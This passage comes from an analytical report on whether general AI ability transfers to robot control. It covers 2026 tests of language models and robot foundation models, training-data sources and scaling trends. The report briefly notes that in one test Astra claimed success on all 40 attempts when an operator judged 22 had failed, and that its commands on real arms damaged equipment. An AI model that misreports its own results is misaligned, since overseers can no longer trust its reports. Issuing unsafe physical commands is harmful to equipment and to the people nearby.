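The evolutionary explanation also does not fit well with the order in which robots have gained physical skills. Running is very old and very useful for survival, so it should be among the last skills robots master. But *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) reports that a robot at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Fung thinks laundry is a more telling test. At most, then, the paradox supports a rough order in which machines master much abstract work before they can reliably handle varied objects.

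How long the gap lasts depends on why handling objects is hard, and experts disagree on the reason. Physical Intelligence blames a shortage of data, because nobody writes online about how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan. If that is the whole problem, the gap will last until somebody records enough examples. If Erdil is right, robots may need better learning algorithms, which could take researchers a month or decades to find.

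The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg puts more weight on geometry and physics. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, he notes that a hand has perhaps 20 degrees of freedom, while language is a single string of words. He also gives the example of pushing a pencil across a table with one finger. The pencil soon swings to one side, and nobody can predict exactly how, because its path depends on tiny points of contact hidden underneath. People manage by curling their fingers around the pencil so that it can't slip away. A smarter AI wouldn't predict the pencil's path any better, but it might quickly learn to use a robot's fingers the same way.

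For premise 1, the paradox is therefore a reason not to assume that an AI trained to do desk work will already be good at controlling a robot. It applies much less to an AI that learns every kind of skill as efficiently as a person, since that AI would by definition have closed the gap in algorithms that Erdil describes. The paradox can't be used to estimate the length of the delay in either case. Moravec expected capable robots far too early and Holson overestimated how long his medals would take, so forecasters need evidence about how quickly AI learns to control actual machines.

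## What happens when general-purpose language models control robots

The most direct way to test premise 1 is to connect a general-purpose language model to a robot. Many research teams did this in 2026, and the results depend a great deal on the model's role. The model can plan the steps of a task and leave the movements to other software, write the program that controls the robot, or choose each movement itself while the robot works. Success at planning or programming shows that desk-work skills are useful in robotics, but only the third role tests whether an AI that is good at mental work can also control a body.

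### The timing problem

A control loop that runs 50 times a second allows 20 milliseconds for each decision, and language models take far longer. Berman, Ilie and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested twelve models for *Claude plays robotics* (2026). A model usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two camera images, and the Claude models often took 15 to 60 seconds when they reasoned at length first. At those speeds, the loop would run 250 to 3,000 times between instructions. These delays are too long for a model to react to a cup slipping off a table, which hits the floor in under half a second.

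Researchers can remove the delay by pausing the simulated world while the model works, which shows what it could do if it were faster. The robotics company Galbot did this when it had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, control a simulated humanoid on an obstacle course. The company reports in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that 30 seconds of walking took 250 requests of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of waiting. Even on its fifth attempt, the robot stopped six and a half metres short of the goal, while a specialised motion generator reached it in 13 seconds. Speed wasn't the only problem, because each request called for 1,625 numbers describing half a second of motion, and the movements Astra specified for the body and limbs were poorly coordinated.

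A robot arm bolted to a table is much easier for a language model to control because it can hold still while the model computes the next move. The model outputs a position and angle for the gripper, ordinary geometry software calculates the joint angles, and the arm's own controllers make the rapid motor adjustments. This is good enough for stacking blocks slowly, but not for catching something that slips.

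### Planning the task

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) isolated planning by using a robot with almost nothing to control, a small wheeled platform with a camera and no arms. The robot's job was to deliver butter in an office. Language models chose simple actions such as driving forward, taking a photograph or going to a point on the map. Three people who steered the same robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand, completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%.

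The failures came mostly from spatial and social judgement. When a rule limited each drive to four metres, the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of the walls. When the person waiting for the butter had moved elsewhere, no model noticed and asked where they were. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, a version trained specifically to reason about the physical world, scored 27%, lower than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. (This doesn't show that the special training was useless, because Gemini ER 1.5 responded about as quickly as Google's smaller Flash model and may be a version of it.)

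Planning has improved a lot since then. Galbot gave GPT-6 Astra a single forward-facing camera and no map, and it followed written directions to the right place in 46 of 50 simulated trips, compared with 36 for the best of the specialised navigation systems. Astra was less reliable at finding objects without directions, succeeding in 41 of 50 searches in one set of buildings and 28 of 50 in another, often after long detours. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra completed 92% of simulated tasks, such as counting, that depend on remembering earlier events. People had scored about 90%, though they used a different interface. None of these tests covers the social judgement that *Butter-Bench* measured, but such judgement probably matters less for a factory robot than finding the right part.

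### Writing the robot's program

A program avoids the timing problem because it runs at full speed once the model has written it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) first tested how much an AI could help people program robots. Eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, couldn't do the tasks and got stuck on connecting to the robot.

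Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 work almost entirely by itself in *Project Fetch: Phase two*. It took under 10 minutes on average to finish the four programming tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes for those tasks, and the team without it had needed 361.

But Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball reliably. Its program got the robot dog behind the ball but then pushed it with poor control. The hard part was noticing how the ball had drifted and adjusting the next push. People using a controller had learned to nudge the ball home, which slightly supports premise 2. This doesn't quite show that people are better than AI at the same job, because the volunteers' own programs failed too, although a researcher with more robotics experience did write one that worked.

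Drone tests gave a similar result but showed a different weakness. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs, the company behind *Butter-Bench*, had 15 models write software for an indoor drone that finds and follows a person. On four of the five parts, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat software that Andon's staff had built with AI help. It fell short on the fifth, spatial perception, because it couldn't build an accurate 3D map from video. When Anthropic tried the whole system on a real drone, the drone flew at a wall that the system had mistaken for a doorway.

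Coding agents can also program robot arms. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which Astra could either command a pair of real arms directly or write and run Python programs for them. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, which included assembly and folding a towel. Each attempt took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

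### A slow planner over a fast policy

Developers usually work around slow models by splitting the work between two models. A language model periodically processes the scene and selects what the robot should do, and a smaller, faster policy produces the movements. Robotics companies such as Figure already build robots this way. The fast policy in Figure's Helix system runs 200 times a second.

When Berman and colleagues put language models in charge of a trained robot policy in a simulated kitchen, every combination did worse on familiar tasks than the policy did alone. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models, did worse than some older models because it kept overriding movements that would have worked. However, the best models had some successes on three unfamiliar tasks that the policy could never complete on its own.

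Galbot found larger benefits with Astra two months later. The company compared Astra alone, a trained policy called π0.5 alone, and Astra supervising the policy:

| Simulated test | Astra alone | Policy alone | Astra over the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten two-armed tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Ten one-armed tasks, mostly picking and placing | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Fifteen household tasks on a mobile robot | 33% | 23% | 39% |
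| Ten tasks with multi-fingered hands (average score with partial credit) | 17 | 44 | 62 |

The policy had specific training for the two-armed tasks and the multi-fingered hands, but not for the one-armed tasks, where its suggestions were mostly a hindrance. The difference was even clearer in the household tasks. On combinations of steps that were not in the policy's training, Astra alone succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts, while the policy succeeded once. This supports premise 1, since general knowledge helped most on tasks that the robot training did not cover.

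The results for hands are less encouraging. Astra supplied only 12% of the movements in the successful combination. The policy supplied the rest, which it had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. Most of the dexterity therefore came from robot training data, a topic covered under premise 3.

### Choosing the movements

In July 2026, the best model in tests by Berman and colleagues completed only 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when controlling robot arms directly. In September, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on 42 simulated two-armed tasks in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, a higher score than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which scored 19.3%.

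That is a remarkable result for a model without specific training for these tasks, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because Astra received written descriptions of the tasks and the policies didn't. Astra's performance also varied widely, from 31% on tasks with open-ended instructions to only 4% on those that needed precision. It never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which one trained policy did 59% of the time. The researchers also tried Astra on real robot arms but stopped because its commands were repeatedly unsafe and damaged the equipment.

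Leet and colleagues tested nine models on a real two-armed robot, with tasks such as stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each attempt allowed 40 moves, and models received partial credit for unfinished tasks. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%. The models usually identified the right next step, but they ran out of moves or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen cap so that it shot out of reach. More moves would almost certainly have raised the scores.

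Cost is also a problem, because "cognition solved" requires a competitive price. The fastest set-up, a version of Astra, completed about 54 subtasks an hour at $4.51 each, where a subtask might be putting a single object in the safe. It therefore cost roughly $245 an hour, about eight times the wage in Binder's estimate, for work that a person could do much faster. The cheapest model cost only 38 cents per subtask but took more than four minutes for each.

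### Why direct control fails

Many failures come from locating objects imprecisely. In tests by Leet and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol closed the gripper on nothing in about 60% of their grasp attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for several stronger models. Berman and colleagues let models move a cursor over the camera image to read the object and distance at any point. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Extra reasoning made no major difference to how well the Claude models handled objects.

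Other failures come from not knowing how to take hold of something. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models in simulation. The models scored 86% to 99% on following instructions but only 39% to 47% on general manipulation, where the leading trained policies scored 63% to 66%. The researchers attributed most of the manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to handle particular objects. Astra grasped a pot badly when given the original instruction, but held it well after written advice to use both handles.

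Advice like this can help a lot. In *CAPEX* (2026), Astra reported success in all 40 of its attempts at two tasks on real arms, but the human operator judged that 22 had failed. With a framework that included advice on lining up a grasp and pinching a rim, it succeeded in 40 of 42 attempts. An AI that can do desk work could plausibly write such advice for itself, so these failures are only a mild problem for premise 1.

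Problems with fine control of contact look harder to fix with words. Huang and colleagues found that Astra couldn't line up an Ethernet plug with its socket or a phone with its charger. It also failed to stack bowls using robot hands with 20 finger joints each, even after the researchers supplied the positions of the fingers and palm. Galbot placed an object securely in a simulated hand and asked Astra to keep turning it. Astra kept a cylinder at the target angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a network trained only on that task. Astra usually held on to the object but hardly turned it, because turning requires some fingers to let go and move while others keep their grip. The trained network could also make decisions more often, which may explain part of the gap.

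### Does robot skill rise with general ability?

The best available evidence on whether better cognition improves robot control comes from comparing generations of models, and most of it shows improvement. Using the same interface, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of 2,100 attempts and Astra in 22.5%. In *VIA* (2026), an unmodified coding agent controlling robots succeeded 38%, 73% and 100% of the time with three increasingly capable OpenAI models. Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score on their real robot arms doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. It would be a mistake to extrapolate that rate, because it comes from a handful of models over a few months and a score of 48% can double only once more.

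Progress is also uneven. GPT-6 Sol missed grasps almost as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In *ManipScope* (2026), a simulated benchmark, GPT-6 Astra put a cup on a pad in four of five attempts, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in one of five. Five attempts are too few to show a real decline.

A rising score wouldn't support premise 1 if developers had simply trained the newer models on robot data. Ilie and colleagues say that Claude's progress did not come from a concerted effort to improve its robotics. *Embo-Harness* (2026) offers indirect evidence that Astra had not mainly memorised robot movements. If it had, it should be good at specifying joint angles, but its success rate fell from 43% to 20% when it had to use them instead of gripper positions. This is suggestive at best, because Astra had only one fewer success after the same kind of change in a ten-task test by Huang and colleagues.

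So far, language models' control of robot arms has improved along with their desk work, as premise 1 predicts. It has improved much less on tasks that require precision. On Zhang and colleagues' precision tasks, the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.5 to 4% with Astra, while one of the trained policies reached 20%.

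## Robot foundation models: how they work and what they can do

Specially trained policies still beat general-purpose language models at precise work, and the most ambitious of these policies are robot foundation models. A robot foundation model is a single network trained on many tasks, and often on many robots, so that developers can adapt it to a new job instead of starting from scratch. Most are vision-language-action models, which contain a language model.

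Robot foundation models therefore offer a second way to test premise 1. If their dexterity comes mainly from the language model, better AI for desk work should lead directly to better robots. If it comes mainly from recordings of movement, solving cognition would improve robots less by itself, and the argument would depend more on premise 3.

### From camera images to movement

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, has a typical design. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). An encoder converts the pictures into tokens, the lists of numbers that language models process. The words and joint positions also become tokens, so the model can treat all its inputs as one sequence.

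This sequence passes through the backbone, the large part of the network that has already learned from images and text. In π0.7 the backbone is Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, turns the backbone's internal signals into an action chunk, a short run of movement commands. Each chunk has 50 steps, or one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a new chunk based on more recent pictures.

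Working in chunks keeps the movement smooth while the network computes, and the model can tolerate a delay of up to 240 milliseconds. That is far shorter than the delay of a general-purpose language model, but a slip can still go uncorrected for several tenths of a second.

The action expert also has to allow for most tasks having several good solutions. Suppose half the people who recorded demonstrations reached round a bottle on the left and half on the right. A network that simply minimised its average error would aim between the two routes and knock the bottle over. Many developers avoid this with flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually adjusts them until they form a plausible movement.

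To train the network, the developers take a recorded movement *a*, generate random noise *ε* of the same size, and blend them in a random proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The network *v* receives the blend, the proportion, the observations and the prompt. It has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. In the standard form of the method, training minimises the squared error of that prediction:

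Loss = average of ‖v(x, τ, observations, prompt) − (a − ε)‖²

When the robot is working, π0.7 starts from random numbers and takes five steps, each in the direction the network predicts. The first step may point between the left and right routes. But the starting numbers are usually slightly closer to one route, and the later steps lead to that route alone.

Minimising this loss roughly means making the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the pictures and the prompt. This is still imitation learning, so a model trained on recordings of clumsy movements will learn to move clumsily.

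### Learning from mistakes and practice

Ai and colleagues kept and labelled the clumsy recordings that developers usually throw away. Each recording has a label for its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and people mark the stretches where the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed close to that of the fastest recordings.

To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained versions of the model on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. Adding the worse recordings could make the model worse without labels, but it kept improving when labels were included. This supports premise 3, because robots produce a lot of failed attempts and developers can now learn something from them.

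Some of the most valuable recordings came from reinforcement learning on real robots. Physical Intelligence had earlier built π\*0.6, a group of specialist models that each practised a job such as folding laundry, making espresso or building boxes. Its training method, Recap, rewards reliability and speed. Practice can improve on demonstrations because a robot that only imitates copies its operator's hesitations and gets few examples of how to recover from errors the operator never made. Those errors matter most in precise work, where a slightly crooked grasp at the start can ruin every later step.

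The company then trained π0.7 on recordings of the specialists' practice. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.7* (2026), the general model matched each specialist's success rate and completed more laundry and boxes per hour than the specialists did. When Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 without any of the recordings that robots had made by themselves, it did significantly worse on all these jobs, especially in successes per hour. One model can therefore learn skills that several others acquired through practice, but physical robots still have to do the practising.

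### New robots and unfamiliar tasks

In the most impressive test of π0.7, the model had to fold shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms with rather imprecise two-fingered grippers. The company had many recordings of a smaller, lighter robot folding shirts, but no recordings of the industrial arms folding any laundry. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts.

Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators tried the same thing. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and got slightly further through the task on average, at 90.9% against 85.6%.

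π0.7 used different movements on the larger arms than operators had used on the small robot. The operators had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better. In another test, the small robot had used one hand to hold a bag open and the other to put a shirt in. A single large arm could reach higher and put the shirt in without a second hand to hold the bag.

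This is evidence that skill can carry over from one machine to another. The industrial explosion would need that if companies kept changing their robots. It also gives premise 2 some support, since quite crude hardware folded shirts under both human and AI control. But the human score is for people's first attempts. A person would normally improve over the next few hours, whereas π0.7 would need more training to improve. The model's training also included recordings of the arms doing other work, so they were not completely new to it.

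Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, but 60% to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The model could do some short new tasks immediately, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones. When someone asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

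The robot did much better when a person talked it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer" or "pick up the potato." The company then used those instructions to train a second model to choose the next step, and the robot could do the task without a coach. This required no new recordings of anyone steering the robot through it.

Physical Intelligence calls this compositional generalisation, meaning the model combines skills it learned separately to do something new. After a long search through its own recordings, the company found only two relevant episodes, both of a robot closing an air fryer. It also found examples in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings.

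The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* raises a good objection to this account. In the DROID clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to putting in a potato. The model might therefore have recalled a similar example instead of working out something new.

Ai and colleagues concede that their data is too large to be sure which tasks are new, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" what it has learned. They argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation and that users won't care about the difference. That is fair for users whose tasks resemble something in the data, but the difference matters for a forecast about all physical work, because a model that can only remix will fail when the data lacks part of what a task requires.

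In one experiment, removing the 20% of recordings with the most varied tasks substantially hurt performance on new tasks, much more than removing a random 20% did. The model's ability to handle new tasks seems to depend heavily on the variety of robot tasks in its training data.

The company's business model also suggests that general skill is not yet enough for most paying work. In October 2026 it opened its latest models to other firms through *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a service that lets customers upload their own recordings and fine-tune a model for each application. Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that investors might value the company at about $20 billion before it had any revenue.

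### Models that predict what will happen next

A vision-language-action model only has to output movements. A world-action model also predicts what the cameras will show as the robot moves. If the robot is about to lift a towel by one corner, for example, the model has to predict how the rest of the towel will hang.

The extra task may help in two ways. The model may learn how objects behave, which should help with objects it has never handled. It can also learn from ordinary video, which shows what happened but doesn't record joint commands. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its world-action model, DYNA-2, on more than a million hours of first-person video, roughly 170 years of waking life.

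π0.7 uses part of the same idea. A separate image-generating model draws the scene as it should look a few seconds later, perhaps with the gripper closed round a fridge handle, and π0.7 receives the picture as part of its prompt. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 learned much faster with such pictures, because it then only had to work out which movement leads from the present scene to the future one. The pictures also significantly improved its shirt-folding on the industrial arms.

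But video doesn't directly show how much force a hand applies, which matters in contact-rich tasks. Two hands can look identical while one grips a screw firmly and the other is about to drop it. A model could therefore become excellent at predicting images and still learn little about how hard to squeeze.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

The humanoid company Figure has released several generations of its Helix system. The first, described in *Helix*, paired a slow planner with a fast policy. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast policy controls the whole body, including the legs and individual fingers, using fingertip touch sensors and cameras in the head and palms. These robots did long household jobs, but they were trained on data from the places where they would work.

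Figure tried to get past that limitation with Helix 2.5, released in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots make beds, fold towels and put away toys. The robots had trained on these three jobs, but not in these homes or with these objects. Tencent Technology's article *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* says the robot got no credit for unfinished work, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

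The results for each job appear in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark. They are set beside the scores for π0.7 here, but the tests differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking:

| Test | What was new to the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, tasks in its training data | Little | Often above 90% |
| π0.7, unfamiliar tasks or pairings | The task, or doing it with that robot | 60–80% |
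| π0.7, folding shirts on industrial arms | Doing laundry with those arms | 80% |
| Helix 2.5, making a bed | The home and the bedding | 67% |
| Helix 2.5, folding four towels | The home and the towels | 62% |
| Helix 2.5, putting away 13 to 15 toys | The home and the toys | 40% |

Overall, Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. The score for toys is low partly because forgetting one toy counted as failing the whole attempt. If the robot had the same independent chance of success with each toy, a 40% success rate for the whole job would mean about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel. A robot with these skills is much closer to being useful than you would guess from its overall score, but an owner would still have to check its work.

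Tony Zhao, who runs the competing home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that Figure's robots had failed nearly half the time and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generality. His company's ACT-2 system succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1%. But each attempt involved only one garment, so the gap in reliability is smaller than it looks.

Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, went further and took Figure's numbers as proof that imitation learning doesn't generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place. That seems too strict. A robot that makes two-thirds of the beds in homes it has never entered has clearly learned something that carries over, even if it is too unreliable to leave unsupervised. Figure itself says it has not solved general humanoid robotics (Salvador, 2026,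 *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

Other companies are taking a similar approach. Generalist has released three models since 2025, GEN-0, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5, on the theory that more data and larger models will steadily improve robots, as they did language models. NVIDIA announced robotics models in March 2026, along with software for training and testing robots in simulation. 1X claims only basic autonomy for its home robot, NEO, and lets owners book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

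### How much the language model contributes

Helix 2.5 is evidence that robot dexterity doesn't have to come from a language model. Helix 02 had started from a vision-language model, but Figure started Helix 2.5 from random weights and trained it on Index, the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour. Figure then fine-tuned the network on robot data for each of the three jobs. The full system succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical version that skipped Index.

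So a robot can make beds in unfamiliar homes without a language-trained backbone. The experiment doesn't show that such a backbone is useless, because Figure compared Index with no earlier training rather than with a language-trained backbone. 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology) reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of Helix 02 with half as much data for each job. This hints that training on recordings of people acting prepares a robot better than training on text and pictures, but the two systems may differ in other ways. Figure had also chosen the jobs in advance, so the robots never had to make sense of an unusual request. A fairer test would train the same policy twice on the same robot data, once with a language-trained backbone and once without, and then give both versions unfamiliar tasks.

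General knowledge helped π0.7 most in understanding requests. It could respond correctly when asked for the object someone would use to eat soup, and it improved further with pictures from the image-generating model, which had learned from a vast range of images and video on the web. Ai and colleagues also asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though all its recordings showed food going from a fridge to a microwave. The pictures were critical to its success on this task.

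The same pictures helped with folding shirts, so knowledge from the web can apparently improve movement as well as understanding. How much of the improvement came from the web is hard to say, because the image-generating model had also trained on robot recordings and first-person video. The backbone's contribution is just as hard to isolate, because Physical Intelligence kept training it on robot movements.

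π0.7's backbone has 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it couldn't come close to doing all desk work. Yet π0.7 folded shirts on unfamiliar arms about as reliably as expert operators did at first, while GPT-6 Astra, which is far better at desk work, couldn't plug in a cable. These were different tests, but Physical Intelligence found a similar pattern when it attempted Holson's household challenges, where only the model with earlier robot training completed any tasks.

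This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of premise 1, in which skill at desk work is enough by itself. The dexterity of current robots seems to come mostly from movement data. We can infer much less from this evidence about an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, because none of these models comes close to that.

Better cognition could still help robots make better use of the dexterity they already have. 极客公园 (GeekPark) reports that GPT-6 changed what some roboticists expect from generalisation, because it tries something, examines the result and changes its approach. A conventional vision-language-action model may just repeat the movement that failed. A strong language model could also replace the person who coached π0.7 through the air-fryer task, and Physical Intelligence suggests that future robots might think through a task and revise their plans in a similar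 way. This would work best for jobs made up of movements the policy can already perform. A policy that had never learned to start a screw without crossing the thread would need to practise that first, even with perfect coaching.

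## Where robot training data comes from and how much is needed

Robot foundation models learn most of their dexterity from recordings of movement, so premise 3 depends partly on how quickly companies can get more of these recordings. People had already spent decades writing web pages, books and messages for each other, and language model developers could copy them almost for free. The text didn't even need labels, because a language model trains by predicting the next word, which is already on the page. But hardly anyone had a reason to record the motor commands a robot needs until they wanted to train robots.

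### The 100,000-year gap

In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset at the time contained about one year of recordings. People had collected it in slightly under a year, so at that rate, collecting a ChatGPT-sized training set for a robot would take about 100,000 years.

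The reading time is easy to check. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 131 million words a year and about 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is a reasonable figure for the training text of a large language model. The waiting time is much less reliable because it assumes that data collection never speeds up. If the total amount of data collected doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 years' worth after 17 years.

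The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equivalent to an hour of robot operation. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words. In the same time, a robot with two seven-jointed arms that receives 50 commands a second generates 2.5 million joint commands, plus video. The robot hour contains far more raw data, but most of the commands are almost identical to the one before, and an hour spent folding the same towel may teach a policy very little. In *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (The Robot Report, 2025), Goldberg says he expects robots to need much more data than language models did, because physical skills are more complex.

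That may be true of current training methods, but the size of the internet isn't a measure of how much practice it takes to use a pair of hands. People are a better guide to what is possible. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, which is equivalent to 13 years of round-the-clock recording. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore face a gap of about 13 to 1 on Goldberg's scale. This comparison is slightly generous to the AI, since a person also starts with a brain shaped by evolution and can feel everything they touch. The gap is therefore fairly small if "cognition solved" means that AI can learn like a human, but it is a serious obstacle if the phrase refers to desk work.

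### Four ways to record movement

Teleoperation records exactly what a policy needs, camera images paired with the robot's movements, but it is slow. Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data. People can also collect data without a robot by doing the task with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera. Xiaomi trained *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings. With egocentric video, people use their own hands, and software estimates where their fingers are. The newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* mentions an open design for a recording headset with less than $200 of parts. Deployed robots can also save recordings as they work.

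| Source | Main cost | Example of a large collection | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An operator's wages and a robot | About 1 year, the largest Goldberg reported in 2025 | Movements the operator can't produce through the controls |
| Hand-held grippers | A person's time and the device | Over 100,000 hours, or 11 years | Separate finger movements, and the limits of the robot's own arm |
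| Egocentric video | A headset, plus wages unless the person is working anyway | Over 1 million hours, or 114 years | Robot commands, hidden fingers and contact forces |
| Robots at work | Little extra, if the robot already pays its way | 22 years from package-sorting machines | Almost every other task |

(Simulation is a fifth source, but it is much less reliable for handling objects than for walking or flying.)

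The package-sorting machines come from Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded. They collected their 22 years of data over four calendar years while sorting more than 100 million packages, about one every seven seconds of recording. The dataset is 22 times as large as the largest teleoperated collection he knew of, but it would probably not teach a robot to cook, so hours are a poor measure of data unless you also know how varied the data is.

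General-purpose robots would record varied work, but they don't exist yet. Goldberg suggests starting with one narrow job and using conventional engineering, such as geometry and motion planning, to make the robot reliable enough to sell. The data it records on the job can then help it learn related jobs, as when Ambi's machines went from sorting packages to stacking them. This route fits premise 3 quite well, because much of that engineering is desk work that abundant AI labour could do.

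The million hours of video belong to Dyna Robotics. If human video counts as robot data, those hours shrink Goldberg's gap from a factor of 100,000 to roughly 900. Goldberg doubted in 2025 that human video should count, because software couldn't recover finger movements from it precisely enough. Several teams have since tested whether imprecise movements are good enough for training robots.

### EgoScale

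*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and two universities, is the most informative of these tests. It trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 6,015 tasks in homes, shops, workshops and factories. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The model then learned to predict the person's next wrist and finger movements.

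The researchers tested the result on five difficult jobs: rolling up a T-shirt, sliding a single card off a tightly stacked deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and transferring liquid with a syringe. The robot received 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each job, except the T-shirt, for which it received 20. They repeated the experiment with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of the video, and average task completion rose at every step, from 0.30 to 0.71.

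It is tempting to extend that line:

- Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours takes log₂(20) ≈ 4.32 doublings.
- The gain per doubling is (0.71 − 0.30) / 4.32 ≈ 0.095.
- Reaching 1.0 takes another (1 − 0.71) / 0.095 ≈ 3.1 doublings.
- That comes to 20,000 × 2^3.1 ≈ 170,000 hours.

Dyna already has about six times that much video. Zheng and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off by 20,000 hours, but they don't extrapolate beyond the range they measured. When they discuss further gains, they mention larger models as well as more video.

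The line should flatten for several reasons. A completion score can't go above 1. It also includes partial credit, so the easy points tend to come first. For example, a robot earns 0.4 for grasping the tongs, before it has touched any fruit. The points still missing at 0.71 are probably for the harder parts of each job, such as lining up a syringe with a narrow tube. New video also becomes more repetitive as a collection grows, unless someone deliberately seeks out new tasks.

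The model's prediction error has to level off too. The researchers fitted this formula to it, where *D* is the amount of video:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The fit is almost perfect, but the paper defines *D* in hours, which would make the squared error negative at 20,000 hours, and that is impossible. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015. Even then, the formula predicts zero error at about 3 million hours. The trend must flatten before that, because two people will pick up the same cup in slightly different ways, so the error can't reach zero.

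Dyna's own results show that straight-line extrapolation is unreliable here. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that DYNA-2's overall score on 14 tasks was 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% after training on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours, an average gain of 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Extending that trend in a straight line puts a perfect score at about 19 billion hours, over 100,000 times the figure from EgoScale. The tasks and scoring differ, but no forecast should depend on a method this sensitive to them.

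The evidence that training on human video helps robots is much better. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on real robots rose with each addition of human video, up to 7,831 hours, while the amount of robot data stayed fixed. Goldberg told The Robot Report in 2025 that no robot could change a light bulb. A year later, the robot in *Motus2* (2026) completed a bulb-screwing task in 18 of 20 attempts after training on human video and then on robot data. A version that skipped both stages but had the same final training on the task never succeeded.

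### Sudden success and familiar scenes

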